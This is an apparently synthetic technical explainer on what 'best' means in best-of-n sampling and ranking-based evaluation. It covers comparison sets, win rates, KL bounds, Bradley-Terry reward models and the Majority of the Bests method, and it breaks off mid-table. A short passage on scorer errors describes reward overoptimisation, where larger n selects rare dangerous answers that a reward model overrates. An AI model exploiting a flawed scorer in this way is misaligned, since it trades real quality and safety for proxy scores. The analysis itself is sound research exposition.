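# What "best" means in best-of-n selection and ranking-based evaluation of AI outputs

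## Why "best" needs a stated comparison set

In best-of-n selection, a program draws several answers to one prompt from a language model (an artificial intelligence, or AI, system that writes text) and returns the highest-ranked one. In ranking-based evaluation, people or other AI systems compare answers from different models, and evaluators use those comparisons to rank the models. In both, which answer or model is "best" depends on which ones were compared.

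Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and suppose that a model writes four answers:

- A: "Six minutes, then straight into cold water."
- B: "Six minutes."
- C: "Somewhere between four and ten minutes."
- D: "Twelve minutes."

A cook who ranks the answers by how useful they are to a beginner puts A first. If A is removed, B becomes the best answer, even though its wording hasn't changed. B also comes first with A present if the ranking is done by the designer of a voice assistant, who wants the shortest correct reply. If the model had written only "Twelve minutes", "Fifteen minutes", "Twenty minutes" and "Until it floats", the cook could still name "Twelve minutes" as the best answer, even though following it would produce a solid yolk.

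Each of these answers is a candidate, and together the candidates form the comparison set. The scorer is whatever ranks them, here the cook or the designer. On a public leaderboard, the candidates are whole models.

### What linguists say about superlatives

A superlative such as "tallest" or "best" picks something out of a set, so it has no definite meaning until the set is clear. Coppock, Bogal-Allbritten and Nouri-Hosseini (2020), in *Universals in superlative semantics*, studied superlatives in 92 languages and needed a definition that would work across all of them. They counted a construction as superlative if it describes something as having a property to a uniquely high extent "among elements of an explicit or implicit comparison class".

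*Climbing the highest mountain* (Tieu and Shen, 2021) describes two readings of "Ben put the tallest plant on the bookcase" that differ in their comparison sets. The absolute reading compares plants, and means that the one on the bookcase is taller than every other plant in question. The relative reading compares places, and means that Ben put a taller plant on the bookcase than he put anywhere else, though there may be a much taller one he never touched. "This model gave the best answer" has the same ambiguity. It can mean that no better answer to the question exists, or only that the other models in the test did worse.

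Neither reading implies that the thing singled out has much of the property. *Norm-Relatedness in Degree Constructions* discusses a Russian sentence that means "Katja is not tall, but she is taller than Sergej", and groups Russian superlatives with comparatives of this kind. The best of several answers may be bad, just as the tallest person in a short family may be short.

Writers often leave readers to infer the comparison set. *Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2025) annotated 3,146 superlatives from Wikipedia, news, product reviews, dialogues and novels, and about 42% of them had some implicit element. For each superlative, the annotators recorded the target (the thing singled out), the comparison set, the property compared, and any restriction the surrounding text puts on the set. In a news item about bank cards, they read "The most popular cards were Visa Gold"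 as a comparison among the Visa cards that people in Romania paid with in 2004, taking the country from an earlier sentence.

Language models recovered these sets only in part. A T5 model with three billion parameters, which Pyatkin and colleagues trained for the task, reproduced the annotated set exactly in 25% of cases from the sentence alone, and in 31% when it also had the preceding paragraph. Exact match is a harsh test, and two human annotators reached only 33% in the last agreement check, mostly because they ordered or trimmed the same words differently. GPT-4 could answer in plain English, and human evaluators accepted its description of the set for 77.9% of single sentences. The figure fell to 62.9% on superlatives with an implicit element when GPT-4 had to use the whole paragraph. Unlike the 42% figure, these scores depend on the models tested in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak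 evidence about newer ones.

The T5 model's guesses about the kind of comparison varied widely for some sentences when it had no context, but became consistent once it had some. Those sentences tended to be bare questions such as "Which one is best?", which is roughly what evaluators ask the people and models that compare AI answers.

### Scorers, best-of-n and win rates

A reward model is a trained substitute for raters, the people who compare answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a model that gives any response a score, with higher scores for the sort of response that raters picked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to adjust a language model.

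A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. *OSCAR* (2026) describes pairwise comparison by judges as a standard way to evaluate language models, but its own data show that a single verdict can be unreliable. One of its 18 judges, given the same two responses in both orders, chose whichever came first in more than 99% of judgements. Judges also disagree with one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), four judges rated each answer on its own, and their agreement was 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Changing the judge can therefore change which answer is ranked best.

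Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to one prompt and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that, unlike RLHF, best-of-n uses the reward model only to choose an answer, not to train the language model.

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model or method wins against a stated opponent. If its answers beat the opponent's on 60 of 100 prompts, its win rate is 60%. The same answers might win on 90 prompts against a weaker opponent. Researchers who study best-of-n often report its win rate against the base model, which is the same language model giving a single answer.

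### Four claims in one word

When someone calls an answer the best, they may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What the answer is measured against |
|---|---|
| First among those drawn | The other candidates at hand |
| High in the model's own distribution | Everything the model might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write it |
| Best attainable | Every answer that anyone, or any available system, could give |
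| Good enough to use | A standard that comes from the use, whatever the other answers are like |

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-ranked of the answers drawn. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that this may be the least bad of several unacceptable answers. They had a small language model continue film reviews, used a sentiment classifier to decide which continuations were acceptable, and trained a reward model on simulated choices. Over 1,000 prompts, the reward model rated an unacceptable winner as acceptable in 104 cases with one draw and 210 cases with 32 draws, even though the average quality of the winners rose over the same range. This is one small experiment with artificial raters, and the rates may be quite different elsewhere, but the best answer drawn can be unacceptable whatever the rates are.

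An answer that ranks high in the model's own distribution has a high base quantile. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the base quantile as the probability that a random answer from the base distribution, from which the candidates are drawn, scores no higher than the answer in question. An answer with a base quantile of 0.99 scores at least as high as 99% of what the model would write. If the model solves the problem only once in a thousand tries, that answer is still wrong. Coming first among a few draws doesn't guarantee a high quantile either, since four independent draws all land in the lower half about one time in sixteen.

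The best attainable answer can be useless. An expert may recover half the words in a water-damaged letter, which is as much as anyone could, but a court that needs the missing sentence can't use the transcription. An answer can also be good enough whether or not a fuller one is available, as "Six minutes" is for someone who asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk.

### Scores that record only differences

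A scorer trained on comparisons has trouble with "good enough" for a reason that is visible in the formula behind most reward models and many leaderboards. The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a score $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model the prevalent approach to learning from pairwise comparisons. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(1 − 2)), or about 73%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the exponent at −1 (101 − 102), so A still wins 73% of the time. Subtracting 10 from the original scores makes both negative, and the probability is still 73%.

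The training objective contains only the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so, as Pukdee and colleagues point out, the data determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer to a question about eggs scores 2 and an answer to a question about tax scores 5, the comparisons don't show that the tax answer is better, or that either is any good. Zero marks the border of acceptability only if someone has set it there, for example by letting raters reject every answer on offer, as Rho and Lee propose.

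### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit model extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets by making a candidate's chance of selection proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. Adding a third candidate with a score of 1 changes the chances to roughly 58%, 21% and 21%, but A remains 2.7 times as likely to be picked as B.

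This constancy is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the version that Xu and colleagues use, for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}$$

where $P(A \mid S)$ is the chance that a person who chooses from $S$ picks A. In words, the relative standing of A and B does not change when a third candidate comes or goes. For a scorer that ranks without any randomness, the corresponding condition is that if A ranks above B in one set, it ranks above B in every set that contains them both. Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences over text violate IIA, most plainly when the newcomer repeats an answer already in the set.

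Removing an answer can change the winner without violating IIA. When A was removed from the list of egg answers, B moved into first place, but B, C and D kept their order. Anyone who objects that "the set changed the result" therefore needs to specify whether the winner changed or the relative order of the remaining answers did.

### Three routes from the set to the verdict

The comparison set limits which answer can win, because a scorer can't return an answer that was never sampled. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that for best-of-n, with the language model and n held fixed, no reward model does better than a perfectly accurate one. But given the four bad boiling times, even a perfectly accurate reward model returns "Twelve minutes". Its scoring is already correct, so only other candidates would improve the result.

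A comparison set can also shape a scorer's learned scores, before the present candidates exist. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry fit has to compromise, and it gives the most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data. If the developer samples A and B often and C rarely, the fit puts A above B. If B and C are common and A is rare, it puts B above A, even though the raters' preferences are the same. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever a Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that supplied the answers. An exact fit doesn't remove the dependence either. Pukdee and colleagues analyse training pairs that match a best-of-n winner with an independently drawn answer.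 The learned scores keep the correct order, but the gaps between them depend on n and on the base distribution.

Finally, the other candidates can affect the judgement itself if the scorer sees them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, distinguish pointwise scoring, which considers each candidate alone, from setwise scoring, which considers each alongside the others. A deterministic pointwise scorer always gives an unchanged candidate the same score, so changing a third candidate can't reverse the order of two others. Converting the scores into percentages over the set makes the numbers depend on one another but doesn't change that order. A setwise scorer can reverse it, and some tasks require this. For example, a scorer asked for the median of 2, 5 and 8 should choose 5, but if 1 replaces 8, it should choose 2. A deterministic pointwise scorer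 can't choose correctly in both cases because it always ranks 2 and 5 in the same order.

The egg question is different, since the time an egg needs doesn't depend on the other answers. Seeing them might still help a judge notice a mistake it had missed, so a changed rating isn't necessarily a worse one. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* compared ratings of the same answers with and without other answers in view, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The ratings shifted in opposite directions for different judges, and hardly at all for one, Qwen2.5-7B, so the judges don't seem to have been making the same correction.

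## Best-of-n sampling and how n and the sampler decide the winner

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers independently, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If two answers tie for first, the program picks one at random.

A pointwise scorer scores each answer on its own, but whether an answer wins depends on the other answers in the batch. Its chance of winning therefore depends on n and on the base distribution set by the model, prompt and sampling settings.

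### The chance that each answer wins

Let $z$ be a random answer from the base distribution. For any particular answer $y$, define

$$F(y) = P(z \text{ scores no higher than } y), \qquad F^-(y) = P(z \text{ scores strictly lower than } y)$$

$F(y)$ is the base quantile from the previous section. $F^-(y)$ leaves out $y$ and any answers that tie with it, so if no two answers have the same score, $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$.

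Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use these quantities to work out how often each answer wins. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them score no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^n$. The chance that all n score strictly lower is $F^-(y)^n$. When the first of these events happens without the second, the top score in the batch is $y$'s score, and so

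$$P(y \text{ wins}) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Suppose a model writes the four answers about boiling an egg with the probabilities below, and the scorer ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst.

| Answer | Base probability | $F^-$ | $F$ | Wins when n = 4 | Wins when n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Six minutes, then straight into cold water." | 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 34% | 81% |
| B: "Six minutes." | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 53% | 19% |
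| C: "Somewhere between four and ten minutes." | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13% | 0.03% |
| D: "Twelve minutes." | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2% | almost never |

With the same model and scorer, the program returns B more often than anything else when it takes four draws, but usually returns A when it takes 16.

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so $F$ and $F^-$ are nearly equal and ties hardly matter. A candidate at base quantile 0.9, which is better than nine-tenths of what the model writes, then beats the other n − 1 draws with probability $0.9^{\,n-1}$. This probability is 0.73 for n = 4, 0.21 for n = 16 and 0.001 for n = 64.

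The sampler matters as much as n. Suppose a stronger model would write something better than the same answer half the time, which puts the answer at base quantile 0.5. As one of four draws from that model, the answer wins with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, down from 73%, even though its wording and score haven't changed.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however good the scorer is. If a model writes the right proof once in a million tries, best-of-64 returns that proof at most 64 times in a million.

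### Temperature, prompts and near-duplicates

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it shifts probability towards the answers that were already likely. In the egg example, C is the most likely answer, so a lower temperature might cut A's probability from 10% to 2%. A would then appear in a batch of four about 8% of the time instead of 34%. If A had been the most likely answer, lowering the temperature would have made it appear more often.

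Changing the prompt can have a similar effect, since asking for instructions that a beginner could follow would probably make A more common. The prompt also affects how many different answers are possible. Extra draws mostly repeat earlier ones for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which was one of the prompts Beirami and colleagues tried with Google's Gemma 9B model. They also constructed a case with five possible answers in which the best one had a probability of one in 10,000. As n grew, the winner's distribution soon stopped changing, and it changed again only when n approached 10,000.

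An exact repeat takes up a draw without adding a candidate, so a batch with three copies of B and one of C compares only two answers. Near-duplicates can do more harm, because a learned scorer may give each rewording a slightly different score, so an idea that appears in ten wordings has ten chances at a high score. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n is correct when the highest score among the correct draws exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones, and each of these top scores tends to rise with the number of draws in its group. A common mistake can therefore beat a rare correct answer even if the scorer usually prefers the correct one.

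### Win rate and distance from the base model

Without ties, the base quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is the largest of n such numbers. It falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is also the win rate against a single fresh draw from the base model, since a winner at quantile 0.8 beats a fresh draw 80% of the time. Beirami and colleagues give a quicker argument, in which best-of-n gets n of n + 1 draws and the remaining draw is its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the top one, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

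Researchers also want to know how far selection moves the output away from what the base model would normally write, because they take a small move as a sign that the model's other abilities are intact. They usually measure the move by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-n returns, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and average over the answers returned. Without ties, an answer at quantile $u$ becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. The average of $\log u$ over the winners is −1/n, which gives

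$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | Win rate against one draw | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Several earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate when ties count as half a win. If a model gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate levels off at 75% because the opponent gives the same good answer half the time, which is a tie. In the egg example with n = 4, the true win rate is 77% and the true divergence is 0.57, while the formulas give 80% and 0.64.

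In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the divergence bound again under weaker assumptions, which let different answers share a score. He also explained why extra draws raise the average score by less and less. If the base model's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the scores. With the divergence formula substituted for KL, this limit is about 1.1σ for n = 4, 2.5σ for n = 64 and 3.4σ for n = 1,000.

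### Close to optimal, by one measure

A developer could instead retrain the model to favour high-scoring answers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate against the base model that any such method could reach at a fixed KL divergence. The optimal distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{cF(y)}$, where the constant $c$ sets how far the distribution moves, while best-of-n multiplies it by $nF(y)^{n-1}$.

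The two curves are very close. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum is about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows. This calculation assumes that ties are negligible and that the scorer's ranking is the true one. Under those assumptions, no retraining method can raise the win rate above best-of-n's by even one percentage point at the same divergence. Retraining can still save money, because best-of-n generates n answers for every question, and Gui and colleagues go on to train a model to imitate the winning answers.

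They chose win rate because comparisons show which of two answers is better but not by how much. Any change to the scores that keeps their order therefore fits the judgements equally well, and such a change alters the average score but not the win rate.

Win rate against the base model is informative only when a separate judge, such as a person or a test suite, decides the contest. If the scorer that picks the winner is also the judge, the win rate for n = 4 is 80% for every model and every scorer, as long as there are no ties. This holds even for a useless scorer that assigns a random number to each possible answer.

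Even with a perfect judge, a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the winning output may still be wrong or worse than one from another company's model.

The divergence also doesn't capture some differences that users would notice at once. Gui and colleagues found that models with similar estimated divergence could differ widely in answer length.

One alternative uses no comparison set. The program draws answers until one reaches a preset score, then returns it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a quarter of the base model's answers pass, the program needs four draws on average, as many as best-of-4, and its win rate is 87.5% instead of 80%. But it also moves further from the base model, with a divergence of 1.39 compared with 0.64. At equal divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate.

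### A larger n also selects for scoring errors

So far the scorer has been right about everything. Now suppose that ordinary answers are worth between 99 and 100 points, spread evenly, but one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous instruction and is worth 0. The scorer ranks the ordinary answers correctly but puts the dangerous ones above them. It ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

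If the scorer rates dangerous answers above all sound ones, best-of-n returns a dangerous answer whenever the batch contains one. When each draw has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, this happens 0.4% of the time with four draws, 6.2% with 64 and 63% with 1,000.

Mroueh recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as optimisation against a trained reward model continued, the model's own scores kept rising while a "gold" score that stood for real preferences eventually fell. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. With one publicly available reward model as the scorer, best-of-n at first raised the share of correct answers, then lowered it as n grew.

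It is hard for a developer to know where to stop, because the right n depends on how the scorer errs on rare answers, which the developer is least likely to have checked. It can also differ from one prompt to the next.

### Why two analyses reach different verdicts

Huang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that best-of-n is in general not a good way to use an imperfect scorer, even with the best possible choice of n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, concluded that it is. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and their results don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

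Both papers examine how far best-of-n falls short of a better way of answering, which they call the comparator. Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in average true quality, on a numerical scale. They measure the scorer's error, $\varepsilon$, as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true quality of the base model's answers. Their coverage number, $C$, measures how well the base model already covers the comparator's output. It is the average, over the comparator's answers, of how many times more likely the comparator is than the base model to write each one. If the comparator writes only the top 1% of what the base model writes, in the same proportions, $C$ is 100.

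With true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their limit on the shortfall of best-of-n is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term rises, because a larger batch also contains more answers the scorer gets wrong. The best n balances the two and leaves a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that a more elaborate method reaches this limit. For ε = 0.001 and C = 16, the shortfalls are roughly 0.025 for best-of-n and 0.004 for the more elaborate method. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n cannot improve on its cube-root rate.

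The InferenceTimePessimism method uses one batch of draws to set a cut-off score, then accepts each answer in a second batch with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Unlike best-of-n, which always takes the top-scoring answer, it often picks one that scores slightly lower, so a few overrated answers have less influence. A separate setting controls how strongly the method prefers high scores. With that setting fixed, the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows.

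Sriraman and Block change the assumptions as well as the measure of success.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | True win rate against the base model |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared difference from true quality | Share of random pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly |
| Gap between comparator and base model | Average probability ratio, C | Share of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base probability |
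| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal in general | Optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |

They object to squared error because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n returns. They also argue that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so it's unclear whether a true numerical quality exists. Their limit on the shortfall again has two parts. One grows roughly in proportion to n times the share of misranked pairs, and the other shrinks as a larger batch gives better access to the comparator's answers. They prove that no other method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall in win rate.

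In the example with the dangerous answers, average quality and win rate favor different methods. A single draw averages 99.4 points, while best-of-64 averages only 93.8 because 6.2% of its answers score zero. Yet best-of-64 beats a single draw about 92% of the time, since nearly all its other answers are slightly better than the opponent's. The win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as an answer that is only slightly worse than the opponent's. Sriraman and Block explain the difference between the two papers' results in the same way. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues construct rely on rare answers that have a large effect on average quality but barely affect a win rate.

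When quality has only two levels, such as correct and incorrect, the average and the win rate are equivalent, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by both. For other tasks, the choice between them depends on whether the size of a failure matters and can be measured. A company whose agent can delete customers' files should care about the average damage, which a win rate doesn't show. For the style of a chat reply, average true quality may have no clear meaning, because people can say only which version they prefer.

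Sriraman and Block also propose a simple safeguard, which is to draw n answers and return one at random from the top 1/M of them, where M is a chosen number. With M = 64 and 6,400 draws, the answer comes from the 100 highest-scoring ones. In the example above, this rule would return a dangerous answer about 6.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% for ordinary best-of-6,400. Scoring errors still cause some harm, but the harm no longer grows with the number of draws. Measured by win rate, InferenceTimePessimism can do worse than this rule by any factor, so each method is safe only under the measure used in its own paper.

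The guarantees for win rate are weaker against opponents other than the base model. Sriraman and Block extend them to any opponent that is never more than L times as likely as the base model to write a given answer, but the shortfall from scoring errors then grows by a factor of L. A much stronger opponent may often write answers that the base model almost never produces, which makes L very large and the guarantee of little use.

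### Returning the most frequent winner

Best-of-n is random even when the scorer is deterministic, because another batch of samples might have a different winner. Rakhsha and colleagues examined one maths question that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-n raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% however large n became. On about 175 of 500 maths questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. On many of these, the correct answer is the most likely winner but isn't certain to win.

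Their method, Majority of the Bests, estimates that most likely winner from n answers the model has already written and the scorer has rated. The program picks m of the n at random, putting each one back before the next pick, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring pick. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the final answer that won most often. This adds negligible computation because the language model doesn't run again.

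The resampled sets must be smaller than the original batch. If their size m equals n, the top-scoring answer appears in about 63% of the sets and wins every set it appears in, so the method always returns the same answer as best-of-n. A common choice for m is the square root of n, which is about 11 for a batch of 128. The top answer then appears in only about 8% of the sets, so other answers can be selected.

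Suppose that the highest-scoring of nine draws ends in "12" and the next three by score end in "15". The formula for the winner's distribution still applies, with the nine draws in place of the base distribution. With m = 3, "12" wins 1 − (8/9)³, or 30%, of the sets through its top-scoring solution, while the three solutions that end in "15" win (8/9)³ − (5/9)³, or 53%. The program therefore returns "15", even though the top-scoring solution ends in "12". With m = 9, the top solution alone wins 65% of the sets, so the program returns "12".

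Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, with three language models and two reward models, and it beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B with the GRM reward model and 128 draws per question. The plain majority vote ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer.

| Questions | Best-of-n | Plain majority vote | Majority of the Bests |
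|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 66.1 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

Some of the improvement comes from pooling samples that reach the same final answer. The largest gain on MATH500 was with Llama-3.1-8B and the other reward model, ArmoRM, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 62.9%. An older method that adds up the scores of the samples behind each final answer also reached 62.9% in that setting. All three language models are small and date from 2024, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current systems.

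The method helps most when the correct answer is the most likely winner but still loses often. It hurts when a wrong answer is the most likely winner, because best-of-n would sometimes be right by luck and the vote removes that chance. It can also hurt when the scorer is accurate but the model rarely solves the problem. If only one solution in a batch of 128 is correct, an accurate scorer would pick it from the full batch, but most of the resampled sets would not contain it.

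The program also has to detect when two answers agree. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two essays almost never match, so there would be no matches to count.

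## Reward models trained on best-of-n comparisons

Best-of-n can also produce training data for a reward model. A developer can have a language model write N answers to a prompt, ask a rater or a judge to pick the best, and record that answer as "chosen". The "rejected" answer is either a random one of the remaining N − 1 (best-vs-random) or the worst of them (best-vs-worst), which takes a second judgement. If the chosen and rejected answers are identical, the developer discards the pair. With N = 2, this is ordinary pairwise comparison. N describes only how the developer built the training data, and the finished reward model may choose from batches of any size.

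The chosen answers get better as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues asked what a Bradley-Terry model learns from the resulting pairs. They assume that all raters share one true ranking of the answers to each prompt, with no ties, and always find the true best of a batch, so neither disagreement nor careless labelling affects their results.

### What the learned scores measure

The calculation is simplest when the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the base distribution instead of a member of the batch. Let $p(y)$ be the chance that the model writes $y$ in one draw, and $w(y)$ the chance that best-of-N returns it. The data contain $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected in proportion to $w(y)\,p(y')$, and the reverse in proportion to $w(y')\,p(y)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of $y$ when the data compare the two:

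$$\frac{w(y)/p(y)}{w(y')/p(y')}$$

In a Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two scores. The model can therefore match every pair at once with the score

$$r(y) = \log\frac{w(y)}{p(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is an arbitrary constant. So the learned reward records how many times likelier selection has made an answer, on a logarithmic scale.

To see why the ranking survives, take the formula for the winner's distribution, $w(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, and divide it by $p(y) = F(y) - F^-(y)$. The result is

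$$\frac{w(y)}{p(y)} = F^{N-1} + F^{N-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{N-1}$$

A better answer has a larger $F$ and a larger $F^-$, so this sum is larger too. That holds for any $N$ above 1 and any base distribution that gives both answers some probability.

The same is not true of the distances. The base probabilities used earlier for the four egg answers (10%, 30%, 40% and 20%) give the following gaps in learned score.

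| Gap | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| B over C | 0.63 | 1.70 | 6.8 |
| C over D | 1.39 | 3.69 | 16.9 |

The calculation doesn't use the cook's opinion of how much better one answer is than another. Even if she thought C and D were about equally useless, the widest gap in the reward model's scores would still be between them.

For long answers, $F$ and $F^-$ nearly coincide, so the sum is close to $N F^{N-1}$. The gap between two answers is then

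$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For answers at base quantiles 0.9 and 0.5, the difference in score is (N − 1) ln 1.8, or 0.59 when N = 2 and 4.1 when N = 8. A developer who reads these as differences in Bradley-Terry scores would expect the better answer to win 64% of comparisons when N = 2 and 98% when N = 8. Both percentages are too low, because the raters by assumption prefer the better answer every time.

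Changing the sampler also stretches the scale. If a stronger model puts the same two answers at quantiles 0.5 and 0.1, the gap between their scores becomes (N − 1) ln 5, which is 1.6 for N = 2 and 11.3 for N = 8. Score differences are small near the top of the range. With N = 8, an answer at quantile 0.99 scores only 0.67 more than one at 0.9.

None of this matters if a developer uses the scores only for best-of-n, which depends only on their order, but RLHF depends on their values. It usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $r$ is the log ratio above, β = 1 reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly. With β = 0.5 and answers that rarely repeat, the result is best-of-(2N − 1). A developer who goes from N = 2 to N = 8 and leaves β at 0.5 has therefore moved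 the target from best-of-3 to best-of-15, perhaps unintentionally.

### When both answers come from one batch

A fresh draw beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1). If the "rejected" answer is drawn independently, it is therefore the better of the two in a third of pairs for N = 2 and a ninth for N = 8. These inverted pairs keep the gaps between learned rewards finite, although they look like mistakes.

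In practice the two answers come from the same batch, so the chosen one is always better, and the same answer wins every time a given pair appears in the data. A Bradley-Terry model assigns a win probability of 1 only when the gap between scores is infinite, so no finite scores fit the data exactly. Training can keep reducing the error by pushing the scores further apart until something else stops it, such as a limit on the size of the scores. The gaps then depend on that limit and on which pairs are common in the data.

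Pukdee and colleagues prove that this matters less as N grows. They compare the score gaps learned from best-vs-random pairs with those learned when the rejected answer is independent. If scores have a fixed cap, the average squared difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1. The difference shrinks because inverted pairs, in which the rejected answer is better than the chosen one, become rare. If answers never repeat, the two sets of training data differ in only 1/(N + 1) of their probability.

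For best-vs-worst pairs, the rejected answer in the reference case is the worst of a second, independent batch of N. The learned scores again keep the true order, but on a different scale. For answers that rarely repeat, the gap between quantiles 0.9 and 0.5 is now (N − 1) ln 9, which is 2.2 for N = 2 and 15.4 for N = 8. The scale stretches equally at both ends, so the gap between quantiles 0.5 and 0.1 is the same.

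Here the proved limit on the error is a constant times $\rho^N$. In the proof, $\rho$ is one minus the probability of the single best or single worst answer, whichever is rarer. The limit eventually falls faster than 1/(N − 1), but it falls slowly if either answer is very rare. In the egg example, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\rho^{16}$ is 0.19. If a model would write its best possible essay once in a million tries, $\rho^{16}$ is 0.99998, so the limit barely constrains the error.

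Both theorems also compare capped scores with each other. The gaps in the log-ratio formula grow with N and eventually exceed any fixed cap, at which point the formula no longer describes what either reward model learns. The theorems still imply that the practical and independent pairs train similar models.

### Wider gaps and fewer comparisons in the middle

A wide gap between two answers makes their order easier to learn from limited data. An estimation error of 1 can reverse the order of two answers that are 0.59 apart but not two that are 4.1 apart. This alone would favor drawing as many answers as resources allow.

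But the best answer in a large batch is almost always excellent, so two mediocre answers are seldom paired. The table gives the share of training pairs in which both answers come from the middle half of the base distribution (quantiles 0.25 to 0.75), assuming answers never repeat.

| N | Best-vs-random | Best-vs-worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
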